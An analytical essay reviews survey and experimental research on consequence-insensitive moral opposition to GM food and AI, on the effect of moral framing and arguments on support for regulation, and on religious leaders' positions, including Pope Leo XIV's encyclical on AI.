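Kurt Gray, who also led the critique of "purity" as a separate part of morality, disputed nearly all of this. In *No Absolutism Here*, a commentary on the survey, Gray and Schein (2016) reanalysed the data and argued that opponents condemn GM food because they think it does harm, even if scientists consider it safe. Gray and Schein could not find a single pamphlet, book or website that condemned GM food while acknowledging its benefits.

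Gray and Schein argued that if consequence-insensitive opponents really ignored harm, their support for regulation should be unrelated to how risky they think GM food is, or at least less closely related than other people's. Instead, the coefficient linking perceived risk to support for regulation was higher among consequence-insensitive opponents (0.56) than among everyone else they compared (0.41). The coefficient for disgust in the first group was only 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Gray and Schein squared the coefficients to estimate how much variation each factor explains, and put the contribution of perceived harm at more than 30 times that of disgust.

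The three original researchers replied that this calculation was wrong. Squared coefficients measure explained variation accurately only if the predictors are unrelated, and people who find GM food disgusting usually also find it risky. Squaring attributes nearly all of that overlap to risk. With a method that divides the overlap, they attributed 30% of the variation in support for regulation to risk and 8% to disgust, a ratio of just under four to one. Adding anger to the analysis raised the ratio to 5.4 to one.

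They also pointed out that predicting who wants regulation differs from predicting who says "no matter the benefits". When they compared consequence-insensitive opponents with other opponents, disgust carried 2.7 times as much weight as risk. Gray and Schein had accepted that disgust was the best predictor here, but thought it predicted how people describe themselves rather than how they judge.

The reply is convincing on the statistics, but even in the original researchers' figures, perceived risk is by far the better predictor of support for restrictions. A politician who wants to know why voters favour a ban on GM food should therefore ask first about the dangers they see in it. None of these analyses shows whether disgust makes people see danger or seeing danger makes them disgusted.

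The two sides also define indifference to consequences differently. Gray and Schein take it to mean that harm plays no part in the judgement. Their counterexample is child prostitution, which nearly everyone would prohibit, whatever its supposed benefits, because it harms children. The original researchers accept the example but draw the opposite conclusion. They define a protected value as one that people refuse to trade, and people may refuse precisely because they consider the harm so terrible. By that definition, a person can believe that GM food poisons children and still be consequence-insensitive.

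That answer preserves the definition, but the survey still can't distinguish people who would object to a harmless GM tomato from people who object because they think GM food is harmful. Someone who opposes GM food because she thinks it poisons children might change her mind if she learned that it doesn't.

### Disgust or worry?

People call rotten meat "disgusting," but also train fares and politicians, so the original survey's disgust ratings may reflect more than physical revulsion. In three of the four food scenes, participants were more disgusted when the person eating did not know the food was modified. The eater's ignorance does not make the food more nauseating, and the researchers suspected that participants were reacting to deception by the seller.

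Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath*, tried to separate these feelings. They asked 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania about seven unpleasant events, such as stepping in dog mess or shaking a stranger's sweaty hand. In one session students rated how disgusting the events were, and in another, three weeks apart, they rated specific reactions, including nausea, gagging, loss of appetite, a wish to tell someone off and feeling "creeped out". Three weeks after the second session, in what looked like an unrelated survey, they said whether governments should restrict GM food, nuclear power and stem cell research whatever the benefits.

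Students who called the events "disgusting" were more opposed to GM food (a correlation of 0.25), as in the original research. But nausea, gagging and loss of appetite, which are closer to what psychologists mean by disgust, were almost unrelated to opposition. Feeling creeped out did predict opposition, both to GM food and to the other technologies. Royzman and colleagues interpret this feeling as unease about a possible threat.

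Two of the original researchers objected that this interpretation rests on a single slang term, and that gagging is an odd way to measure disgust at a cockroach or a stranger's sores. They had also shown about 1,560 Americans, Germans and French people scenes of someone eating GM food, and asked which of several faces matched their reaction. For a GM salmon, 31% chose a disgusted face and 20% a frightened one, compared with 23% and 19% for a GM apple.

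Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues tested how much people's answers depend on the options they are given in *Measurement is the core disgust problem* (2018). They divided 922 online participants into three groups and asked what they felt about genetically engineering plants and animals for food. In the first group, the only options were "angry" and "disgusted", and 62% chose "disgusted". The second group had 12 options, and only 2.8% chose "grossed out". The third group wrote down what was going through their minds, and 1.7% used a word related to disgust. Words for worry were about three times as common.

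These low figures somewhat overstate the case against disgust because they include the many participants who did not oppose GM food and had no reason to be disgusted. "Grossed out" is also narrower than "disgusted", and only 14% of those who wrote freely mentioned any emotion. But the contrast with 62% shows that asking people to choose between anger and disgust can produce much of the disgust they report.

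The free answers reveal more about how people think about consequences than about their emotions. Of the people who had just said that GM food should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits, 60% wrote only about harm and risk. They may have been giving respectable reasons for a gut feeling, or they may have meant that they don't believe in the benefits.

The role of disgust is therefore doubtful, but the basic survey result still stands. In the Cusimano sample, 74% of opponents were consequence-insensitive, close to the 71% that Scott and colleagues found five years earlier.

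### France, Germany and the United States

The proportion is higher still in Europe. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, report on nationally representative samples from three countries, with 1,599 people in total. An earlier presentation, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019), in *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, gives the breakdown for the whole public:

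| Country | Not opposed | Opposed whatever the risks and benefits | Other opponents | Consequence-insensitive share of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 53% | 12% | 81.3% |
| Germany | 17% | 73% | 10% | 87.4% |
| France | 9% | 85% | 6% | 93.1% |

The figures in the last column, from the 2025 article, are within a percentage point of the others, so the article probably describes the same survey. If so, the opinions it reports date from 2019 or earlier.

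France and the United States differ mainly in how many people oppose GM food (91% and 65%, respectively). Large majorities of opponents in both countries say that nothing would change their minds. On the dolphin question, 568 of 733 opponents (77%) were also consequence-insensitive. A high share of consequence-insensitive opponents may therefore reflect how people answer this question about things they dislike more than it reflects their views on GM food in particular.

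However, Inbar and colleagues found that consequence-insensitive opponents were less willing than other opponents to eat the food, more in favour of restrictions and more willing to take part in activism against it. This makes them a distinct and more committed group, whatever they mean by "no matter how great the benefits".

A German study, *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023), surveyed supporters as well as opponents of genetically engineered food crops. Of the 636 participants, 484 were opponents and 152 were supporters. Opponents received three statements like those in the American survey. Supporters received reversed versions, including one that the crops should be allowed "regardless of how great the risks and how small the benefits".

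Opponents agreed with 2.29 of their three statements on average, and supporters with 1.42 of theirs. The gap appeared among mild, moderate and strong partisans. But the supporters' score is surprisingly high, since hardly anyone can believe that shops should sell a food no matter how poisonous and useless it is, and most of these supporters described their support as only moderate. Some who agreed were presumably just saying which side they were on, and this must be true of some opponents too.

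The German results also don't suggest that opponents simply think less. On three puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, opponents got an average of 0.86 right and supporters 0.82. Both scores are poor, and the comparison doesn't separate opponents who are indifferent to consequences from other opponents, so it is only modest evidence that the indifferent ones aren't answering on impulse. Opponents also rated religion as slightly less important in their lives than supporters did, which is further evidence that this kind of opposition does not depend on faith.

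### The same question about AI

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* applies these methods to AI in four studies. The first examined 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that those about AI used moral language at levels comparable to headlines about GM food and vaccines. Moral language in the AI headlines rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Headlines reflect how journalists write about AI, and readers may not share their outlook.

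The next studies surveyed representative samples of Americans about particular uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it, and most opponents said their opposition did not depend on risks and benefits. They also tended to say that the amount of use didn't matter and that it would be wrong everywhere. An earlier version of the paper, based on two studies, covered four uses, and most opponents were insensitive to consequences for three of them: AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI.

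Far fewer people take this position on AI than on GM food. Even if every opponent of the least popular use of AI were consequence-insensitive, they would make up 44% of Americans, compared with the 46% and 53% who took this position on GM food in the two surveys by Scott, Inbar and Rozin. For the most popular use, the share is at most 6%. Since most of the public has no such objection to any given use, these opponents could support a campaign for a ban but could not form a majority by themselves.

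The researchers also asked whether people object to each use of AI separately. They compared statistical models and found that one with a single underlying factor fitted best. People who are more morally opposed than others to AI art are usually also more opposed to AI companions and legal AI, so one score for each person captures most of the pattern. This is compatible with the large differences between uses that Eriksson and colleagues found, because nearly everyone can object more to robot romance than to an AI-drafted contract while the same people object most strongly to both.

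### Refusing to use AI

In the fourth study, 75 or 573 days after the survey, the researchers gave earlier participants a task on which using AI would have benefited them. People used AI 42% less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moralization. If the average person used it 10 times, someone one standard deviation above average would use it about 6 times.

This is the best evidence so far that people act on such answers. They gave something up, in some cases more than a year and a half after stating their view. The delay makes it unlikely that they were just trying to look consistent, but it doesn't rule out other causes. A person who distrusts AI's accuracy, or who has never learned to use it well, might both score high on moralization and later avoid AI.

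The task also measured only whether people would refrain from using AI themselves, not whether they would forbid others to use it. The survey question does mention prohibition, so some of these people presumably want a ban.

When the researchers asked opponents why they objected, even the most morally opposed usually gave practical reasons. But the psychologist Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers, thinks part of the opposition is a conviction that using AI is simply wrong. He argues that practical worries can't explain why people resist AI in uses as different as art and medical advice, even after they learn that it works (Heterodox Academy, *Can We Think Clearly About AI?*).

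A practical concern can be just as general as a moral one. Someone who thinks a few technology companies are gaining too much power has a reason to resist AI in art, law and medicine at once, and showing that the software works would not address her concern.

### Jobs that people would keep for humans

Much resistance to AI fades when people imagine that it performs better. Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, asked Americans about 940 occupations. The public supported automating 30% of them with AI as it was, and 58% if AI could outperform humans at a lower cost. People opposed automating about 12% of occupations, including clergy, therapists and childcare workers, at any level of performance because they found it morally repugnant.

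These are percentages of occupations, not people, so they don't show how many Americans object unconditionally. They do suggest that such objections are concentrated in certain kinds of work, likely because being human is part of what these workers provide. Parents may want someone who is fond of their child, and a believer may want a priest who shares her faith and will also die one day. A machine could keep the child safer or quote scripture more accurately without meeting those wants.

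For these jobs, "no matter how well it performs" may be a sensible answer. A person who wants a friend's sympathy has no reason to accept a better-worded message from software. Her preference less clearly justifies a law for everyone else.

### Gut reaction, rule or disbelief?

People who say that a use of AI should be prohibited whatever the benefits could therefore have reached that view in different ways. Some may have a strong reaction first and look for reasons afterwards. The earlier version of the AI paper interprets the single factor this way, with moral attitudes forming first and then shaping what people say about the effects of AI. If so, the practical reasons that opponents give would be justifications, and answering them one at a time would achieve little.

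The single factor doesn't establish this, because a general principle would produce the same pattern. A man who believes that judging, consoling and making art should remain human activities will object to legal AI, AI companions and AI art. Responses like his would produce a single factor even if they came from years of thought.

Many respectable moral rules also take the form "no matter the benefits". Most people don't need a cost–benefit analysis to oppose a hospital killing one healthy patient to save five with his organs. A defendant might similarly claim a right to have a human being decide his sentence. If he has that right, reducing the average error rate doesn't justify violating it, just as deterring crime doesn't justify convicting an innocent man. Someone may also hold that no machine should decide to kill a person, even if it would make fewer mistakes than a soldier.

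A survey can show that someone holds such a rule, but not whether the rule is correct for AI. Oldemburgo de Mello, who led the research on AI moralization, addresses the second question in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026). She accepts that an unconditional moral objection to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and about how people come to moralize things.

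Others may not believe the question's premise. Gray and Schein note that opponents of GM food see it as harmful and do not accept that a world of beneficial GM food is possible. When a pollster asks them to suppose that the benefits are great and the risks minor, they may answer about the food they think exists. Such disbelief is at least as likely with AI. Someone who has watched a chatbot invent legal cases may find it hard to imagine one that never does, and may suspect that anyone who asks them to has a commercial motive.

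An early experiment tells us less about this than it first seems to. Scott and colleagues showed 10 arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness and hunger, to some of 355 online participants before asking the four questions. Of these, 29% were consequence-insensitive, compared with 35% of those who answered before seeing the arguments. The researchers reported no reliable change. But the margin of error on that gap is about 11 points, so the arguments could have had no effect or could have persuaded nearly half of those people. (The same researchers later tested arguments aimed at the moral objection itself.)

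Some evidence also suggests that people hold these positions less firmly than they claim. Many American packaged foods contain GM maize or soya, so many people who say they oppose GM food regardless of its risks and benefits probably eat it, though perhaps without knowing. Earlier research on protected values also found that people will set one aside for a strong enough reason, although they can still believe in a rule after breaking it.

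On present evidence, each of the three explanations probably applies to some people. The mirrored German questions suggest that others just want to express strong feelings. Evidence could still persuade some of the 46%, and some of the AI opponents classed as indifferent to consequences.

### How to tell them apart

A better study would change the technology in ways that matter to one kind of objector but not to the others. For example, some people say that courts should never use AI to set criminal sentences, whatever the benefits. The table shows how they should respond to three such changes, depending on whether their objection rests on a gut reaction, a rule or disbelief.

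| Source of the objection | She comes to believe the benefits are real | A human judge makes the final decision | The system becomes familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gut reaction to AI | Still objects | Probably still objects | Objects less |
| A rule that only people may sentence people | Still objects | Objects much less | Still objects |
| Disbelief in the benefits | Objects much less | Objects less if she thinks the judge will catch errors | Objects less only if experience convinces her |

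The first step would be to ask people how likely they think it is that AI could ever sentence more fairly than judges. Suppose that, of 100 people who would prohibit AI sentencing whatever the benefits, 55 say this could never happen. Those 55 have not yet considered the case in the question, so we can take at most 45 of the 100 answers literally.

The researcher would then randomly assign people to read about different versions of the system. Some would read that a judge reviews every sentence and has full power to change it, and others that courts had used the system for 20 years. A third group would read evidence that the disbelievers might trust, such as a favourable assessment by a defence lawyers' association that had opposed the system. The researcher should then ask this group whether they believed the evidence, because disbelief could otherwise be mistaken for indifference to consequences.

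Surveys should also let people refuse to choose. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation*, a study of American and Canadian views on gene editing in farming, draws on research into "taboo trade-offs", in which people find the idea of choosing repugnant and opt out. A questionnaire that accepts only "agree" and "disagree" makes them take part in a comparison they reject, and hides the clearest sign that they reject it.

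Weapons would allow a similar test. A rule that machines must not decide to kill covers a drone that selects its own targets, but not software that schedules repairs or translates intercepted messages, unless its output feeds directly into a decision to fire. If opponents of autonomous weapons object just as much to the repair software, they are probably reacting to AI, or to the military, in general. If they object only to what the rule covers, they are more likely to be following the rule.

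Even this would not separate the explanations perfectly, because a gut reaction can depend on the same things a rule does. A person may feel uneasy about an AI judge *because* no human is in charge, without ever having put this into words, and feel better as soon as a human appears. Researchers might learn more by also asking people to imagine that they are the defendant and can choose between a human judge and an AI that would probably give them a shorter sentence. Someone who believes that only people may sentence people has a reason to choose the human judge anyway.

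## Do moral and religious arguments change minds when they are tested?

People who say nothing could change their minds about a technology sometimes do change them. In a German experiment on GM crops, a fifth of the opponents who said this dropped that claim within minutes of considering a list of possible exceptions. Experiments on moral arguments mostly find similarly modest effects. Researchers have hardly tested religious arguments about AI.

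### Which arguments move opponents of GM food?

Researchers disagree about whether evidence would persuade people who oppose GM food. In 2016 Scott and colleagues expected many opponents to be unmoved by arguments about risks and benefits. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* argues instead that people oppose the food because they think it is unsafe and doubt its value. If that is right, evidence that it is safe and useful should persuade many of them.

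Inbar, Scott and Rozin presented a test of this at a conference in 2019. They compared four counter-arguments, about playing God, naturalness, safety and the moral case in general, and counted how many consequence-insensitive opponents changed their minds. In ascending order, the results were 9%, 15%, 18% and 31%. Their title states that opposition "responds specifically to moral countering", so the 31% must belong to the general moral argument.

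A general moral argument did much better than replies to two specific moral objections, which is odd. Perhaps a reply to the "playing God" objection removes only one of a person's reasons for objecting, while a general moral argument gives them a new reason not to object, such as a duty to feed the hungry. This is a guess, because the slides don't include the wording of the arguments.

The slides don't give the number of participants either. If 100 people had read each argument, the margin of error on the gap between 31% and 18% would be about 12 points, just under the 13-point gap. With 50 people per argument, it would be about 17 points, and the general moral argument might have had no advantage over the next best. Some people also change their answer when a researcher repeats a question, even if they have read nothing in between. The slides don't show a comparison group that read no argument,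 so some of the 31%, and perhaps most of the 9%, may have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the argument.

### Asking opponents for an exception

A larger experiment used questions instead of arguments. In *Mitigating consequence insensitivity for genetically engineered crops*, Inbar and Waldhof (2022) surveyed 3,025 Germans. Of the 1,821 who opposed GM crops, 1,468 (about 81%) were consequence-insensitive.

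The researchers randomly gave each person one of four prompts, then asked the original questions again. *Text Analyses for Identifying and Mitigating Moral Polarization about Genetically Engineered Food* (Waldhof, 2023) gives the detailed results for the consequence-insensitive opponents.

| Prompt | How opponents responded | Share who then dropped the "no matter the benefits" position |
|---|---|---|
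| Write down circumstances in which GM crops might be necessary | About half named at least one | 10.1% |
| Write down benefits that might justify GM crops | About a third named at least one | 8.4% |
| Tick the circumstances in which GM crops would be acceptable | 97.8% ticked at least one | 19.5% |
| Tick your reasons for thinking GM crops unacceptable | 59% ticked only reasons that leave some role for consequences | 4.3% |

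Of the 369 opponents who received the third prompt, 361 accepted an exception, most often if the crops would save human lives (64%) or stop a global problem (44%). Yet minutes later, about four-fifths of the group again agreed that GM crops should be prohibited however great the benefits.

Some of the opponents probably hadn't thought hard about the boxes they ticked. Supporters who said GM crops should be allowed whatever the risks saw a list of circumstances that might make the crops unacceptable, and fewer than half ticked the one in which the crops killed people. The rest presumably would not accept crops that killed people, but may have ticked one or two boxes and moved on. The 97.8% is therefore a poor guide to how many opponents have a real exception in mind.

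This experiment also had no group that skipped the prompts, but random assignment allows the prompts to be compared with one another. The share of opponents who changed their position was 15 percentage points higher with the list of circumstances than with the list of reasons, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the choice of prompt clearly mattered. General attitudes to GM crops moved less, and even the most effective prompt made opponents only a quarter of a point milder on a six-point scale.

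Inbar and Waldhof conclude that "no matter the benefits" expresses a strong moral belief and isn't a literal policy proposal. This fits the data well, and it implies that opponents may concede an exception without changing their position. For example, a woman who says that AI should never sentence criminals may concede that she would accept it in a country where every judge took bribes, but she could still sign a petition for a total ban.

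About 29% of opponents agreed with a reason on the fourth list, that GM crops are sometimes beneficial enough, but people can't recognize those cases and so should never allow them. These opponents care about consequences and think a flat ban leads to better ones than case-by-case decisions. People could oppose superintelligence for the same reason if they believe nobody could tell a safe system from a dangerous one before switching it on. Persuading them would take evidence that regulators could identify safe systems, not just evidence that some systems would be safe.

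### Facts, explanations and man-made food

In 2011 the political scientists James Druckman and Toby Bolsen tested facts and frames together, using GM food and carbon nanotubes (microscopic cylinders of carbon used in new materials). Adding factual evidence to an argument hardly made it more persuasive. Once people had formed a clear opinion, they also tended to interpret new information in its favour. These findings cast doubt on the assumption, which scientists often make, that better information would reduce opposition.

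Teaching people how a technology works may change their minds more than adding a fact to an argument does. Neuroscience News' *Would you eat genetically modified food if you understood the science* describes research in which people who learned the science behind GM food became more positive about it, more willing to eat it and less likely to consider it risky. But *The Role of Trust in Communicating Scientific Consensus and the Environmental Benefits* (2023) reports experimental evidence that messages about GM crops can backfire. People who distrust scientists may become more suspicious when they hear that scientists all agree.

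In a group of marketing studies, researchers encouraged people to think of GM food as man-made rather than natural. According to YFile, the news site of York University in Canada, this reduced moral opposition, and in a field experiment people were more willing to try a GM-labelled food if they saw it as man-made before learning that it was genetically modified. This is probably because people don't expect man-made things to be natural.

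In one of the studies, people whose moral opposition fell also saw more practical benefits in the food. Moral opposition may therefore be one reason opponents see few benefits, which would help explain why lists of benefits persuade so few of them.

The same approach would be less useful to an AI company because people already know that AI is man-made. Reminding them that engineers built a robot nanny would only emphasize how it differs from a human nanny.

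### Moral reframing

Most people argue from their own values, but moral reframing means arguing for a policy in terms of the moral values the audience already holds. The best-known demonstration is by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who noticed that American environmental campaigns mostly talked about harm and care, which appeal more to liberals. In 2013 they tested messages about the purity of nature instead. According to Waldhof, conservatives who saw them became more pro-environment and more supportive of environmental legislation. The usual gap between liberals and conservatives largely disappeared.

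Feinberg and Willer later reported similar results on other subjects. Conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage when the argument for it appealed to patriotism, and liberals became more supportive of military spending when the argument for it appealed to fairness.

Moral language that fits people's values can also strengthen the views they already hold. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), a paper on language models that borrows from this research, calls this entrenchment and distinguishes it from persuasion, in which a message in the audience's own moral language brings them round to a view they had rejected. A sermon against AI companions would add to support for a ban if it converted a churchgoer who uses one, but not if it only made a churchgoer who has always disliked them more certain.

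The evidence that moral reframing works widely is weaker than the evidence from the original experiment. In 2024, a very large study tested 11 kinds of climate message in 63 countries, including one that appealed to loyalty, authority and purity. The most effective message raised support for climate policy by less than 3%. The study was not a strict replication, because it averaged effects across all participants, while moral reframing is aimed at particular audiences. But it suggests that campaigners who switch to the language of purity should expect to gain a little support, but not to eliminate a political divide.

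Campaigners may also find it hard to use values they don't share. Waldhof analysed position papers from the German debate over GM crops and found that opponents referred to sanctity and care more often than supporters did, while supporters referred more often to authority, fairness and liberty. To appeal to opponents' sense of sanctity, supporters would have to argue that GM crops protect something sacred, and opponents might not believe them.

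### Moral arguments against algorithms

The most direct test of moral arguments on a subject close to AI is a 2022 set of three experiments by the psychologist Rabia Kodapanakkal and three colleagues. American adults read messages against crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms. Some messages made a moral case and others a non-moral one, for instance about cost, while a control group read neither.

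Moral and non-moral arguments both made people more opposed to the technology. Moral arguments also made people more likely to see it as a moral issue and less willing to compromise over it, while non-moral arguments made them less likely to see it as a moral issue.

The two kinds of argument may be about equally useful for raising poll numbers in the short term, but they could still have different effects on voters' willingness to compromise. Suppose a legislature is considering a compromise that would let employers use algorithms to reject job applicants if a human reviews each rejection. Voters who oppose the algorithms because of their cost or errors may accept it, but those who have come to see them as an insult to applicants may prefer no law to one that permits them.

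### An environmental warning about AI

Few experiments have measured the effect of any argument on support for AI rules. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), one of the best, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read nothing or one of four short texts. Two texts described how AI could cut energy use in buildings. The other two warned that AI's electricity use could rival that of countries such as Ireland. In each pair, one text cited a scientific source and the other a news article.

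The warnings had a large effect on beliefs. On a scale from −100 to 100, people who read them rated AI's likely effect on the environment 29 points lower than the control group. They also rated its effect on humanity 10.5 points lower, although the texts were only about energy.

Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose much less, by 5.4 points on a 200-point scale, from an average of 41.7 in the control group. The positive texts lowered support by 4.2 points, which could be due to chance.

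Chance could also explain the 5.4-point rise. The researchers had predicted the direction of the effect, so they tested for a change in that direction only. A text with no effect would produce a rise this large about 2.7% of the time. Testing for a change in either direction would double that figure to 5.4%, just above the conventional 5% limit.

Why did such a big change in belief lead to such a small change in policy support? People judge regulation by many considerations, and the environment is only one of them. If the warnings affected support only through beliefs about the environment, each point of lost optimism was worth about 0.2 points of support for regulation:

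5.4 / 29.4 ≈ 0.18

An argument can therefore succeed completely at changing what people believe and still have little effect on what they want governments to do.

These texts were ordinary factual warnings rather than moral arguments, since they never called AI's energy use wrong. A moral argument for AI rules would have to raise support by clearly more than 5 points on this scale to be more persuasive than they were.

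Whether the source was a scientist or a news article made almost no difference. This is weak evidence about religious messengers, because most readers probably see both sources as ways of passing on information, and few belong to a community that looks to either for moral guidance.

### Fairness, rights and justice

The FrameWorks Institute, a US think tank that advises campaigners on communication, has tested openly moral messages. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends that advocates appeal to justice. The supporting research included interviews, focus groups and three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults.

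In the second survey, 2,931 people read one of 12 messages or none. Three of the messages appealed to values, one to fairness, one to rights and one to justice. Each stated a shared belief, said that AI was violating it, especially in "Black, Brown, and low-income communities", and called for corporate accountability.

According to FrameWorks Institute, the justice message helped people see that biased AI harms these communities. But the message stated this directly, and the comparison group read nothing. The appeal to justice may have persuaded people, or they may have only remembered what they had just read. A better comparison would be a message that described the same harms without mentioning justice.

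The survey also asked about ten policies, such as letting citizens sue companies whose AI products cause harm. The FrameWorks Institute has published no figures on whether any of the three value messages raised support for these policies. Its charts cover explanations and metaphors, such as the idea that AI "echoes" society's biases. The largest change in those charts is about 7%, in the belief that biased AI causes harm.

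The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Twelve messages and five sets of questions make at least 60 comparisons with the control group. Even if no message had any effect, about three of the 60 would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The surveys are also old for this subject. They ran from July 2022 to March 2023, and many participants may never have used a chatbot.

FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for advocates, nevertheless recommends leading with justice. That may be good advice for explaining bias, but no published evidence shows that it wins support for regulation, and research on moral reframing gives a reason to doubt it. Appeals to harm and fairness suit liberals somewhat better, and Democrats already favor AI regulation more than Republicans do, so a campaign seeking new supporters might do better with appeals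 to loyalty, authority or purity.

In the focus groups and interviews, some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. When they read that AI has no awareness or consciousness, they seemed reassured and began to talk about it as a tool that people control. This was a success for the FrameWorks Institute, which wanted people to pay attention to biased decisions in policing, healthcare and child welfare, but a campaigner for a ban on superintelligence would call it a failure. A message can increase support for one AI restriction while reducing support for another, so an experiment that measures only "support for regulation" could miss both effects.

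### The missing experiments on religious arguments

None of these experiments on AI used a religious argument. In the closest research, Waytz and Young studied memories of playing God, and Karataş and Cutright studied thoughts of God. Neither pair had participants read a religious argument against AI and then say what governments should do.

No published experiment appears to test whether support for AI restrictions changes when people are told that AI developers are playing God, that machines violate human dignity or that humans alone bear God's image. Nor has anyone clearly isolated the effect of a moral argument for human control. Claims that religious arguments raise support for AI restrictions, or that they alienate people, are therefore guesses.

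The average effect could also be misleading. Suppose half the population is religious, and an argument about God's authority raises support for a ban by 8 points among religious people and lowers it by 8 points among everyone else. The average effect would be zero, and a researcher who reported only that would conclude that the argument did nothing, when it had opened a 16-point gap between believers and non-believers.

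A good experiment would include pairs of texts that differ only in religious content. One group might read that no machine should decide who lives or dies, because people must answer for such decisions. A second group would read the same argument, with the added claim that people must answer to God for these decisions. A third group would read about the risk of errors, and a fourth about something unrelated.

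This experiment would be expensive. A researcher would need nearly 1,600 people for each text, or about 6,300 for all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in support between two texts when about half of people support the policy. Testing whether the argument works differently on religious people would take several times as many people.

### Why agreeing with the pope isn't a framing effect

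*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that favours AI regulation. Respondents saw statements by five public figures, without names and in random order. One easily quoted number from the survey can look like evidence that religious arguments work.

| Speaker | Gist of the statement | Agree |
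|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must develop moral discernment and make systems that reflect justice and reverence for life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and enriches a powerful elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will greatly improve life through faster scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House adviser on AI at the time | The US must cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
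| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be civilization's best creation, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

The pope's statement was clearly the most popular. But the survey can't measure a framing effect, which is the difference a message makes, because everyone saw the pope's statement. The 60% may all have held this opinion for years. Putting the statements in random order was a sensible way to stop one from always influencing the answers to the next, but it didn't create a comparison group.

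The statement also requires very little of anyone except engineers. A libertarian who opposes every AI law can agree that people who build powerful machines should have a conscience, so agreeing with the statement doesn't mean supporting an AI restriction.

Nobody knew that the words were the pope's, so this didn't test religious authority either. The words don't mention God, though "reverence for life" sounds religious. If the pope's name had appeared, some Catholics might have agreed more readily and some other people less.

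Moral language alone can't explain the pope's lead. Andreessen's statement is also explicitly moral, presenting the development of AI as a duty to our children, yet it had the least support of the five, with 31% disagreeing. The statements differ in subject, tone and how much a reader must accept to agree, so we can't tell which difference mattered. I suspect the pope's statement led because it was mild, and a mild secular statement might have done just as well.

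The survey also included an experiment, on a different question. Toscano and Stone asked each person how a candidate's position on AI would affect their vote, and randomly varied the candidate's party and position. Voters of both parties favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Random assignment makes this better evidence than the quotes, although Toscano and Stone warn that people's reports about changing their vote should be treated with caution. Because no candidate gave a reason for their position, the experiment doesn't show whether a moral or religious argument would attract more voters than the policy alone.

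### From a survey to a campaign

In nearly all of these experiments, people read one message and answered questions straight away. Political scientists have often found that the effect of a single message fades within days or weeks. Brodeur and colleagues say future research should examine how long their effects last and what role repeated exposure plays.

Repetition might matter especially for religious arguments, because a churchgoer may hear the same idea many times from someone she trusts and discuss it with friends afterwards. An experiment that shows people one paragraph on a screen could understate the effect of hearing an argument in church over a year. It could also overstate the effect, since participants have to look at the message and churchgoers may not pay attention.

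Outside an experiment, people also hear the other side. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, the warnings raised support for regulation by 5.4 points and the positive texts lowered it by 4.2. If someone read one of each and the effects added up, their support would rise by just over 1 point. Moral arguments would face similar competition, since one pastor may say that AI usurps God's role while another in the same town calls it a gift for healing the sick.

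High existing support limits the effect as well. Suppose an argument persuades one in ten of the people who don't yet support a rule and loses no one who does. For independent safety standards, which 86% of Americans backed in the Quinnipiac poll, support would rise by 1.4 points:

0.1 × (100 − 86) = 1.4

The same argument would add 7 points to support for stopping AI development until its safety can be evaluated, the option 30% chose. An experimenter who tested the argument only on safety standards might report that it had failed.

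If moral arguments for safety standards work like those against hiring algorithms, they could leave support at 86% but make some supporters less willing to accept a weaker law.

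## What do religious leaders ask for on AI, and do believers follow them?

Researchers have hardly tested religious arguments for AI restrictions, but religious leaders have been making them for years. Most of these leaders accept AI as a tool and want people to stay in charge of it. A few want governments to ban superintelligence, or weapons that choose their own targets. It is much less clear whether believers follow them. The best precedent is Pope Francis's 2015 letter on the environment, and Americans' reactions to it depended heavily on their politics.

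### Pope Leo XIV's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter setting out Catholic teaching, to AI. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published it ten days later (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to industrialization by defending fair wages and workers' associations and telling governments to protect the poor. The date links AI with industrial capitalism more than with embryo research.

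Leo begins with two building projects from the Bible, according to the Order of the Holy Sepulchre, a Catholic order of knights. In Genesis, people who share one language build a tower at Babel to reach heaven, and God confuses their speech and scatters them. In the Book of Nehemiah, an official returns to Jerusalem, finds its walls in ruins and gathers a discouraged people to rebuild them.

Leo pairs Babel, an obvious text for anyone who thinks AI developers are usurping God's place, with Nehemiah's rebuilding of Jerusalem's wall. The pairing makes it hard to read building itself as the sin. The projects differ in who builds and for whose benefit. The people at Babel want to make a name for themselves. In Jerusalem, many families repair the stretch of wall nearest their own houses, and partway through the work Nehemiah makes rich lenders return the fields they have taken from poorer neighbours.

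One weakness of the comparison is that hardly anyone thinks they are building Babel. An AI executive who hopes to cure cancer would probably see himself as Nehemiah. To judge whether he is right, we would need to know who owns the system, who gains from it and who can stop it.

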